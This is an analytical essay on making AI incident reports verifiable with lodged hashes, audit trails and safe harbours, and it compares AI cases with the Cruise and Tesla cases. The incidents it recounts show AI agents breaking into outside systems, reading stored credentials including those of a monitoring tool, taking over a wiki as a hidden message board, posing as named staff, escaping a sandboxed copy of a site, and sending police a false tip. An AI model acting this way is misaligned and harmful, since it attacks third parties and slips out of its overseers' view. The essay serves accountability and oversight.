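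Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around access restrictions. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the police about the false tip two days earlier. Anthropic learned of the tip at least two months into the 81-day gap, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have made almost no difference.

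These are only the cases that became public. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before Reuters linked it to the company.

### Records that outsiders already had

The gap can differ between records of the same incident. Philadelphia police had the false tip from the moment it arrived, although they didn't know an AI model had written it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the date of 18 July to the police, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic for it. GitHub likewise had the malicious code as soon as the agent submitted it, and the State Department had the visa applications.

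Outsiders can often check what an agent did to them and when, but they usually have no record of its reasoning or of what staff knew. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' message board on 27 June, and the company described it in a report 60 days later, on 26 August. Constantin notes that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the same monitoring tool. Depending on what those credentials allowed, the agents, as well as anyone at the company, might have been able to change or delete alerts during those 60 days.

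Outside copies can also disappear. AISI and GitHub removed the material the agent had left behind, which was sensible, because other agents had found its messages and reused its accounts. But a later reviewer could examine that material only if AISI or GitHub had kept copies. In October Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The agencies and the White House can compare Anthropic's account with their own records, but members of the public don't know which organisations to ask.

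AISI and Anthropic both eventually examined the transcripts from the AISI incident, and they published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside its limits. AISI's count of ten also includes one GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the two counts agree. Both analyses used AISI's transcripts, so this agreement doesn't show that the transcripts were unaltered before Anthropic received them. After that, however, neither organisation could change them without the other being able to tell.

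### The first 72 hours

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post by Xiyue (2026), proposes a timetable for the period in which a company knows that something has gone wrong but not yet what it means. Xiyue calls it an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism. It has four overlapping stages:

- *Hours 0 to 6.* The company secures its logs, records the versions of the model and the test, restricts access to the files and keeps observations separate from explanations.
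- *Hours 6 to 24.* Staff write a preliminary report that ranks competing explanations and lists missing evidence. An independent evaluator gets secure access to the evidence and can challenge the company's interpretation.
- *Hours 24 to 48.* More experts assess what happened, but public officials decide what to do about it, such as whether to halt access to the model.
- *Hours 48 to 72.* The public learns whether access to the model has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect more, while details that could help an attacker go only to people who need them.

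The first stage is the most useful for later verification. Xiyue observes that the company can get to the evidence fastest but also has strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle on a story quickly. Preserving the records before anyone interprets them makes it harder for that story to influence which records survive.

The second stage would be difficult without agreements already in place. Outside reviewers arrived at OpenAI nine days after its staff connected the alert to the attack, and when AISI published its first report, it was still discussing the scope of a review with METR. Xiyue recognises this and wants secure channels and standards for preserving evidence to be set up in advance.

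The timetable has the same weakness as the legal deadlines, since it can start only when the company notices a problem. For the January incident at Anthropic, it would have started in August.

### A first notice made of hashes

Xiyue doesn't mention hashes, but they would fit naturally into the first six hours. Before anyone had worked out what happened, the company could send a regulator or another agreed outsider a notice containing:

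- a Merkle root for each kind of record, such as transcripts, command logs, alerts and staff messages, with the number of files behind it
- the period and systems covered, and any known gaps
- the time of the first alert and a salted hash of it
- a statement of what the company has shut down and whether it has stopped automatic deletion

None of this requires a theory about the cause. Where faster reporting would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena also suggest a simple first notice, followed by a fuller report after the emergency. Hashing would add very little work. With the earlier assumptions of 20 megabytes per transcript and 500 megabytes a second, one processor core could hash 141,000 transcripts in about 94 minutes, and the list of hashes would take up 4.5 megabytes.

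The company should lodge hashes of far more than the records that look relevant. If Anthropic had lodged hashes of only the transcripts it had searched when it did so on 30 July, the January incident would not have been among them. A root over all 481 million transcripts would have included it, and the proof for any one transcript would need only 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. Hashing that many files in an emergency could take a long time, which is another reason to hash each one when the system saves it.

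The invented case shows how much such a notice would help. The engineer's note about login details is dated 3 July, the company learns of the break-in on 25 July and reviewers first see the note on 20 August. Without an earlier outside record, somebody could have written the note at any time in the 48 days before reviewers saw it. A report on 9 August, the last day of a 15-day deadline, would shorten that period to 37 days if it included a hash of the staff messages. A notice on 25 July would shorten it to 22 days, and a nightly commitment to one.

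The reduction to 22 days would make forgery harder, because a forger would have had only a few hours after learning of the break-in to write the note. But the break-in had already happened by 25 July, so even an immediate notice couldn't prove that the engineer wrote the warning beforehand, which would require a commitment made before the break-in.

### Early notices are often wrong

A company that reports within hours or days will make mistakes. Anthropic said its first search relied on AI agents partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Its account of 30 July was wrong about the number of incidents and the date of the earliest one. An early mistake can alarm people for no reason or, as in this case, make a problem look smaller than it is. Lawyers may also worry that a plaintiff will treat every correction as evidence that the first version was dishonest.

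Interpretation takes longer still. In August AISI wrote that the evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. By October its researchers had rerun the scenario in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers could not have established this within a reporting deadline of a few days.

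This objection is a good reason to keep explanations out of a first notice or mark them clearly as provisional. It is a weaker argument against sending hashes, because a hash contains no account of what happened. A list of hashes can still be incomplete, as Anthropic's first search was, but reviewers can see which systems the notice covers and ask about the others.

Some rules already allow for early mistakes. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The Code of Practice calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If regulators keep every version, reviewers can see how the company's account changed and when. Regulators should make clear that they won't punish honest corrections, or companies will put as little as possible in the first version.

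## Could other safeguards do the job instead?

In many incidents, other safeguards can do most of what a timestamp proof does. Some can also do things it can't, such as recovering a lost file or exposing a report that omits the worst part of an accident. But other safeguards are less reliable for records that only the company holds, especially records of what its staff knew. A timestamp proof would have made little difference to the investigation of a Cruise robotaxi crash in 2023, but it could have saved the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Tesla more than a year.

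### The case for doing without them

Investigators established who knew what, and when, long before anyone could timestamp a file. They compare records that different people kept for different purposes, question witnesses separately and warn them that lying may be a crime. A forger has to get past all of these checks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry already collect extensive data on accidents and near misses through formal reporting systems. They built those systems largely without cryptography.

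The Cruise inquiry shows how much ordinary methods can achieve. One of the company's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, the lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They traced the first company-wide message about the dragging to 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash. They didn't need a hash to establish that time, because a colleague had replied to the message and more than 100 employees learned of the dragging before Cruise met officials that day.

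Disputes after accidents also tend to be about what a report left out, what a company lost or what a video means, and a timestamp proof settles none of these. A careless company might use one to look rigorous.

This argument is probably right for accidents with many witnesses and a public investigator. But investigators know only about the forgeries they caught. US companies backdated stock options for years despite having auditors and directors. AI incidents also offer less to cross-check. Agents working overnight write much of the evidence themselves, often with no human watching. Private reviewers such as METR, whose staff worked at OpenAI for six days, can't compel anyone to produce documents or testify.

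### Records held by the other side

An agent that breaks into another organisation leaves traces on the victim's computers, which the agent's operator normally can't edit. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

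Until that exchange, each company recorded the attack with no reason to make its records match the other's, which makes those records about as strong as this kind of evidence can be. Hugging Face published its full technical timeline in late July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it extremely detailed, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to it. OpenAI's help probably made the timeline more accurate, but it also makes agreement between the two companies' accounts weaker evidence. Reviewers should give more weight to the server logs that Hugging Face saved before 20 July.

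In November, two smaller organisations published reports on the same incident on the same day. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how they tried to insert commands into the site's database and posed as named Epoch staff. Trajectory then directed them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and states that the agents accessed no private data.

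No law required either report. Neely argues that both organisations behaved well because each was certain that the other would publish. This is plausible for events that both could see, since Epoch could check what Trajectory wrote about the agents' requests against its own server logs. But Trajectory also disclosed that there was a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch presumably had no record of that gap, so readers know about it only because Trajectory chose to tell them.

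Even when an incident involves another party, the public may not hear about it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about the German wiki its agents had taken over and used as a message board. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whose agents they have seen. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of cases from the public internet, includes an October entry about what may be agents searching historical newspapers, with the note "Model and operator unknown." Someone with perfect server logs may therefore still not know which company to ask for the transcripts.

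Many incidents leave no records with anyone outside the company. A model that sabotages its developer's research, or deceives the staff who test it, may never contact an outside computer. The engineer's note of 3 July likewise exists only in the company's chat system. In these cases, lodging a hash creates an outside record where there would otherwise be none.

### Taking the records away

After a US air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can take the evidence into its own custody. eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* sets out what the aircraft's operator must do in the meantime:

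- Preserve the wreckage and all records about the aircraft and its crew, including the flight and voice recorders.
- Leave the wreckage where it is, except to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public.
- If the wreckage has to be moved, make sketches, notes and photographs of its original position where possible.
- Keep all internal documents and memos about the accident until the NTSB permits otherwise.

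These rules would suit AI incidents well. A company that has to rebuild a system to stop an attack could save a copy of the system's state first, much as an airline photographs wreckage before moving it.

The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates, because few outsiders understand an aircraft as well as its manufacturer does. It can make a manufacturer a party to the investigation, which lets the company's engineers help gather facts under the direction of NTSB staff. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the NTSB alone decides the probable cause. Parties also need approval to release information about the investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash for releasing information without approval, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. An AI company under similar rules could explain its transcripts to investigators but could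 not choose which ones they saw.

Taking custody of evidence protects only what still exists when investigators arrive. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the blowout. Boeing could not find any record of the work its staff had done on the panel the previous September, and its security cameras had recorded over their footage.

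Everyone knew immediately that the accident had happened, but an AI incident may go unnoticed at first. Investigators can't take custody of the evidence until someone notices the incident, whereas nightly hashes would already cover that evidence.

### Rules for keeping records

US drug manufacturers must document production steps as they perform them. For electronic records, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 also requires an audit trail, in which a computer records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not obscure the earlier version, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review and copy the trail.

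If someone had edited the 3 July note in August to add the sentence about login details, an audit trail could show reviewers the original wording and the date of the edit, whereas a hash would show only that the file had changed. But the company runs the system that keeps the trail, so an administrator with enough access might be able to change both the note and the trail.

An audit trail also depends on honest reporting of its contents. In 2013 the generic drug maker Ranbaxy admitted giving the FDA false dates for shelf-life tests on some of its drugs. It had run some of the tests weeks or months after the reported dates. If Ranbaxy had lodged a hash of its laboratory results every night, inspectors could have seen that those results were missing on the dates it reported.

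Securities regulators used to require stronger protection. From 1997, US brokers that kept electronic records had to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, such as a write-once CD. In 2022 the SEC began to accept an audit trail as an alternative. According to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, a firm that chooses the audit trail must be able to recreate an original record even if somebody has modified or erased it.

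The change makes sense for a regulator that can inspect and penalise firms, but it offers less protection against a firm's own administrators. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) notes that the earlier rules also required an outside company that could download a broker's records and had promised in writing to give regulators access. Since 2022 a broker has been able to name one of its own executives instead. The older arrangement would suit AI reviewers better because they have no inspection powers.

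Neither storage method captures everything that reviewers might want. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers the records a broker must keep, not drafts of them. In an AI incident, an early draft of the company's report could reveal more than the final version. Staff can also discuss an incident in messages that the company doesn't preserve. Between 2021 and 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms that had failed to preserve employees' business messages, sent by text and on apps such as WhatsApp.

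### Criminal penalties and whistleblowers

Under section 1519 of the US criminal code, a person who falsifies, alters, destroys or conceals a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started. A manager could therefore commit the crime by backdating a note in case federal officials later asked for it.

But METR and Redwood are private organisations, so the section might not cover a false record intended only for them. A penalty also deters only people who expect to be caught. If a company thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, the expected cost of a $10 million fine is only $10,000. Lodged hashes would make the law more effective by making forgery easier to detect.

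Insiders sometimes expose forgeries that outsiders would miss. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, reported the company's practices to the FDA and later received about $48.6 million from the settlement, an exceptional reward. A whistleblower, unlike a hash, can tell reviewers about a conversation that nobody wrote down. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers.

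Reviewers can't count on having a whistleblower, though, and a company can dismiss an insider's copy of a note as a fake if there is no lodged hash to check it against.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her with it.

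Cruise staff planned to show regulators the full 45-second video and wait for questions. The next morning, they met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Technical problems prevented the officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required the report to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal repeated the account in the ten-day report and added that there were no updates. Cruise finally mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report, after its majority owner, General Motors, urged it to.

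Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, among other things, but did not find that Cruise staff had intentionally misled regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge's wording closely follows section 1519. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

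A timestamp proof would not have prevented any of this. NHTSA had the full video the day after the crash and could date it from its own records. The written report was authentic and on time but incomplete, and an official could discover that by comparing it with the video.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that the video Cruise played at their meeting on 3 October had ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Cruise had several versions, lasting from 4 to 45 seconds. Several Cruise employees remembered the DMV seeing the full 45-second version, but another agreed with the DMV. A forensic review of the presenter's computer confirmed that it held the full version and had shared its screen for over 20 minutes, but could not determine which version had played.

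Hashes of every version would have proved only that the files existed, which nobody disputed. Cruise could have avoided the argument by sending the DMV the full video before the meeting or by recording the call.

Smith (2024) identified another gap that a timestamp proof alone could not fill. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, but its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and does not mention General Motors' internal discussions. If General Motors had lodged a numbered log of its messages, outsiders could at least have known how many messages existed.

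### The crash data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while its driver looked for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car sent Tesla a file of its camera and sensor data, called a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla searched its indexes, could not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on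 Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that Tesla had the snapshot "on its servers all along".

The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot in October 2024, about 17 months after their first request. They could do so because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computer. A hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the computer's contents and found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

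According to testimony from a Tesla software engineer, somebody at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs believed this was deliberate, while Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. (Rule 37(e), on lost evidence, would have been a poor fit, because the plaintiffs eventually got the data.)

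In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February. Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company.

A timestamp proof could have helped here if Tesla had recorded a hash of each snapshot in an outside, numbered log, labelled with the car that sent it. The plaintiffs could then have shown in 2023 that Tesla had received the snapshot, and Tesla would have had to explain where it had gone. A token kept only by Tesla would have been much less useful, because Tesla could have overlooked it along with the file. The confirmation in the car's computer happened to serve the same purpose as an outside log, but the plaintiffs needed an expert to find it.

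The hash could not have restored the data if every copy had been lost. The plaintiffs depended on police custody of the computer to preserve a copy, and even that nearly failed. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's parts to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and said it was corrupted. The technician testified to never switching on the unit that held the snapshot, but Tesla later acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. A plaintiffs' expert warned that switching it on could start automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk. Investigators of an AI incident could face the same problem if they take custody of files that only the company's own tools can read.

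Even when both sides had the data, they disagreed about what it meant. In the reconstructed video, the car detects a pedestrian from about 116 feet away, a distance it would cover in roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn its driver, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react.

### Choosing a combination

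For records that only the company holds, the best arrangement is probably an audit trail whose hash is stored outside the company every night, plus a duty to preserve the files after an incident. The audit trail would show who made an edit, and the hash would expose later tampering with the trail. The table compares how well each safeguard answers the four questions about a record.

| Safeguard | Did it exist by a given time? | Has it changed since? | Is anything missing? | Are its contents true? |
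|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records held by another party | Yes, for events that party recorded | Yes, for the same events | Only where that party has its own record | Good check on actions, poor check on motives |
| Custody by investigators | Only from the day they take it | Only from that day | They can search, but only what survives | They can test equipment and question people |
| Company-run audit trail | Yes, if the administrators are honest | Yes, on the same condition | Shows logged deletions, not unrecorded conversations | No |
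| Criminal penalties | Discourage false dates | Discourage edits | Discourage concealment | Discourage lies, but not honest mistakes |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes, if they kept a copy | Sometimes | Often the best source | Sometimes |
| Nightly hashes lodged outside the company | Yes, to within a day | Yes, if the file survives | Only with a numbered log | No |

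## What is at stake for trust in incident reporting?

Outsiders who can't check a company's files have to treat them with the same suspicion as everyone else's, even if the company never alters a record. Timestamp proofs can remove much of that suspicion. But they also help plaintiffs and regulators establish what a company knew and when, so many companies will hesitate to submit hashes of their files unless they get something in return.

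### How forgers make honest files less credible

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 100 companies each have an incident and show reviewers a file about it. One company in ten would doctor its file, and a doctored file always looks favourable. The other 90 companies hand over whatever they have, which looks favourable half the time. Reviewers therefore receive 55 favourable files, of which 45 are honest and ten are doctored. If they can't tell which is which, the chance that any one of the 55 is doctored is

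$$\frac{10}{10+45}\approx 18\%$$

A sensible reader will think each of the 45 honest favourable files has nearly a one in five chance of being fake. Readers can believe the 45 unfavourable files, since nobody in the example would forge one. The only honest companies they doubt are therefore those whose records show them in a good light.

Now suppose that every honest company can produce a valid timestamp proof for its file, but only one doctoring company in twenty can. Among favourable files with a valid proof, the chance of doctoring falls to

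$$\frac{10\times 0.05}{10\times 0.05+45}\approx 1\%$$

The chance depends mostly on the one-in-twenty figure. If half of the doctoring companies could get a valid proof, the chance would be 10%, and if all of them could, it would be 18% again. The true figure depends mainly on when companies lodge their hashes. A company that lodges them every night would have to doctor the file before it knew there was anything to hide, but one that lodges its first hash two weeks after an incident can doctor the file first and still get a valid proof.

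Nobody knows how many companies would doctor a file, but a proof helps even a very suspicious reader. If half of all companies would do it, a valid proof would reduce the chance of doctoring from 67% to 9%.

The assumption that every honest company could produce a proof is optimistic, so the next table relaxes it and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Honest companies with a proof | Chance of doctoring, favourable file with a proof | Chance of doctoring, favourable file without one |
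|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 2% | 30% |
| 90% | 1% | 68% |
| 100% | 1% | 100% |

As more companies that are honest adopt proofs of when their evidence existed, a file without one looks more suspicious. This puts useful pressure on companies that haven't adopted them, but it also hurts an honest company whose recorder failed during the incident. Reviewers should ask why a proof is missing before they accept the table's conclusion.

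### Why a company might refuse

A commitment can become evidence against the company that made it. If a lodged hash covered the 3 July note, the company's lawyers could no longer dispute that the engineer wrote it before the break-in. The plaintiff would also learn from a numbered log how many other records to ask for.

Commitments can also expose late discovery. According to Hoefer, the White House demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic's October report of actions that were already months old. If a company lodged the hash of an alert in June and reported the incident in August, regulators could measure the delay to the day. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the reporting period might even start with a dated alert that nobody read.

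Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an information-sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but Wei and Heim found a similar problem in nine safety-critical industries. They write that a reporting system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that few do, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator won't work if fear of fines keeps people from using it.

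These drawbacks are real, but lodging a hash creates less new evidence than companies may fear, because the log already exists and a court can usually order the company to produce it. Lodging the hash mainly stops the company from changing the record or disputing its date, which matters most to a company that intends to do either. A hash also doesn't disclose an incident, so lodging one shouldn't trigger a reporting duty, and regulators could say this explicitly.

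Dated records leave an honest company less room to argue when their contents are embarrassing, but they help it in other cases. If a victim accuses a company of ignoring a warning for a month, the company can use a complete, dated log to show that it received the first alert two days before reporting the incident.

A refundable payment could change the incentives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers could pay before joining a reporting scheme and get the money back in stages if they take part in good faith. The scheme's operator could count nightly commitments as part of good faith. Companies would then have a financial reason to start making commitments before an incident, when they are most useful.

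### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects an organisation from penalties if it meets stated conditions. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours for AI developers to encourage candid, early reporting. It would combine them with independent investigations of the more serious cases.

Whether victims keep a legal remedy depends on how the protection for reporting companies is designed. *Responsible Reporting* proposes to protect companies only from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. Under such a rule, if a company reported that its agents had stolen login details, the report itself would create no new liability, but the victim could still sue over the theft. A broader safe harbour could leave the victim with no remedy. Emergent, a software company, reports in a news item titled *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the White House's Super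 Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Regulators can reasonably waive their own fines to encourage reporting, but they should be more cautious about waiving victims' claims.

US aviation has had a safe harbour for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* recounts. The FAA launched the programme in April 1975 and soon concluded that people would report more if somebody other than the regulator received the reports. NASA, the space agency, took on that job in August and runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

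1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included.
3. For any other report, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy. It then deletes everything in the report that could help to identify the people involved.
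4. The FAA does not ask NASA for the sender's identity and may not use the report to punish anyone.

If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

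The stamped strip provides that proof, so the system already depends on a timestamp from an outside party, which protects the person who holds the strip. An AI safe harbour could use hashes similarly. For example, a regulator could waive the fine for an inadvertent breach if the company had lodged hashes of its logs within a day of the first alert, and withdraw the waiver if the logs later didn't match the hashes. This would give companies a reason to want an early, accurate timestamp.

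The FAA says that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. AI companies would find it harder to stay anonymous, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few developers of the most capable models. Readers would quickly guess which developer's agents had attacked a company that hosts AI datasets. Deleting the identifying details also makes a report hard to check against the original records. That is acceptable for spotting a common hazard, but an independent review of a serious incident needs those records.

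The protection also does not extend to serious harm. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes. An AI version of its system would therefore suit near misses better than an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a similar division in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, with mandatory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for less serious ones. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor reports.

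Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels, and argues that private disclosure can't build trust on its own. ASRS, a confidential scheme, partly answers this criticism by regularly publishing its findings. An AI scheme could do the same, and could also publish salted hashes of its confidential records.

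### Who loses when people doubt a report

Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned publicly about AI and biological weapons while the internal studies behind the warning remained unpublished. Incident investigations now play a similar part in policy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigations of the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry. OpenAI wants governments to place security requirements on other developers, the services that host models and the organisations that use them.

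Those proposals may be good, but they would bind OpenAI's competitors and customers, so lawmakers have reason to check the account behind them. If they can't check it, they may write rules around one company's version of events, or they may ignore a sound recommendation, leaving even a truthful company with less influence than its evidence justifies.

Other developers may lose a chance to learn. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was founded on the idea that companies repeat one another's mistakes when nobody keeps a shared record. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They didn't need proof of any date, because a developer can search its own transcripts after hearing only a rumour.

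Proof matters more when a company praises a safeguard in its report. If the company reports that its monitoring software caught an agent within an hour, other developers may copy the software. They would want to know that the alert came within the hour and that nobody reconstructed the record afterwards.

Victims know what happened on their own computers, but they usually don't know how long the other company had known about the danger. In the invented case, the firm that the agents broke into could ask whether a warning on 3 July would have given it time to change its passwords. The firm can't answer that from its own logs, and the answer might decide a claim for compensation.

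Reviewers risk their reputations on records they can't fully check. If a company's files later turn out to be doctored, readers will trust the reviewer's next report less, even if it concerns a different company. METR has said that worry about future access influenced some of its judgment calls at OpenAI. A lodged hash doesn't remove that worry, but it lets a reviewer establish a date without the company's goodwill, and readers can check that date without relying on the reviewer.

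### What surveys say about trust

Several surveys in 2026 found that Americans had little trust in AI companies, but none asked about incident reports. The closest is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 US adults in June. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose the developer, Anthropic. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. But 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

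Distrust was more widespread when polls asked broader questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from the same month, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Even in a survey run by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

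Companies have also been publishing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an index that scores AI developers on transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Timestamp proofs would probably do little to change these poll results. Someone who thinks AI companies put profit before safety could accept every date in an incident report and still distrust the people who wrote it. In Verasight's survey, 43% said the industry's proposed regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, which is a complaint about motives. Proofs are more likely to influence the reviewers, journalists and officials who read incident reports closely. The strong support for independent review suggests that many people would listen to someone outside the company if that person had solid evidence to check.

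### When a valid proof makes a bad account look good

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what, when and how to report after an incident. A timestamp proof limits how much a company can alter the dates of its files, but the company can still leave out damaging ones.

In the example of the 100 companies, suppose the ten dishonest ones learn that doctored files usually fail the check, so they stop doctoring files and withhold anything embarrassing instead. All ten can now get valid proofs, because every file they show is authentic. Reviewers again receive 55 favourable files, ten of them misleading, so the risk that a given file is misleading is back to 18%. A reader who has heard that a valid proof reduces this risk to 1% would trust the files far too much, and might have been better off having no proof and remaining suspicious.

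Proofs would still stop a company from inventing a warning that nobody gave, although it could hide a real one by omitting records. Omission becomes riskier once the company has lodged a numbered log, because reviewers can ask for the missing entries. The danger to trust is greatest when a company timestamps a few chosen files and advertises its report as "cryptographically verified".

Reviewers should not let a company use that phrase when its only support is dates. A report should state what the proof covers and, beside that, how many records are unpublished. In the invented example of a commitment to OpenAI's transcripts, the label could read: "These 30 excerpts existed by 14 July. The company has not published the other 1,299,970 entries."
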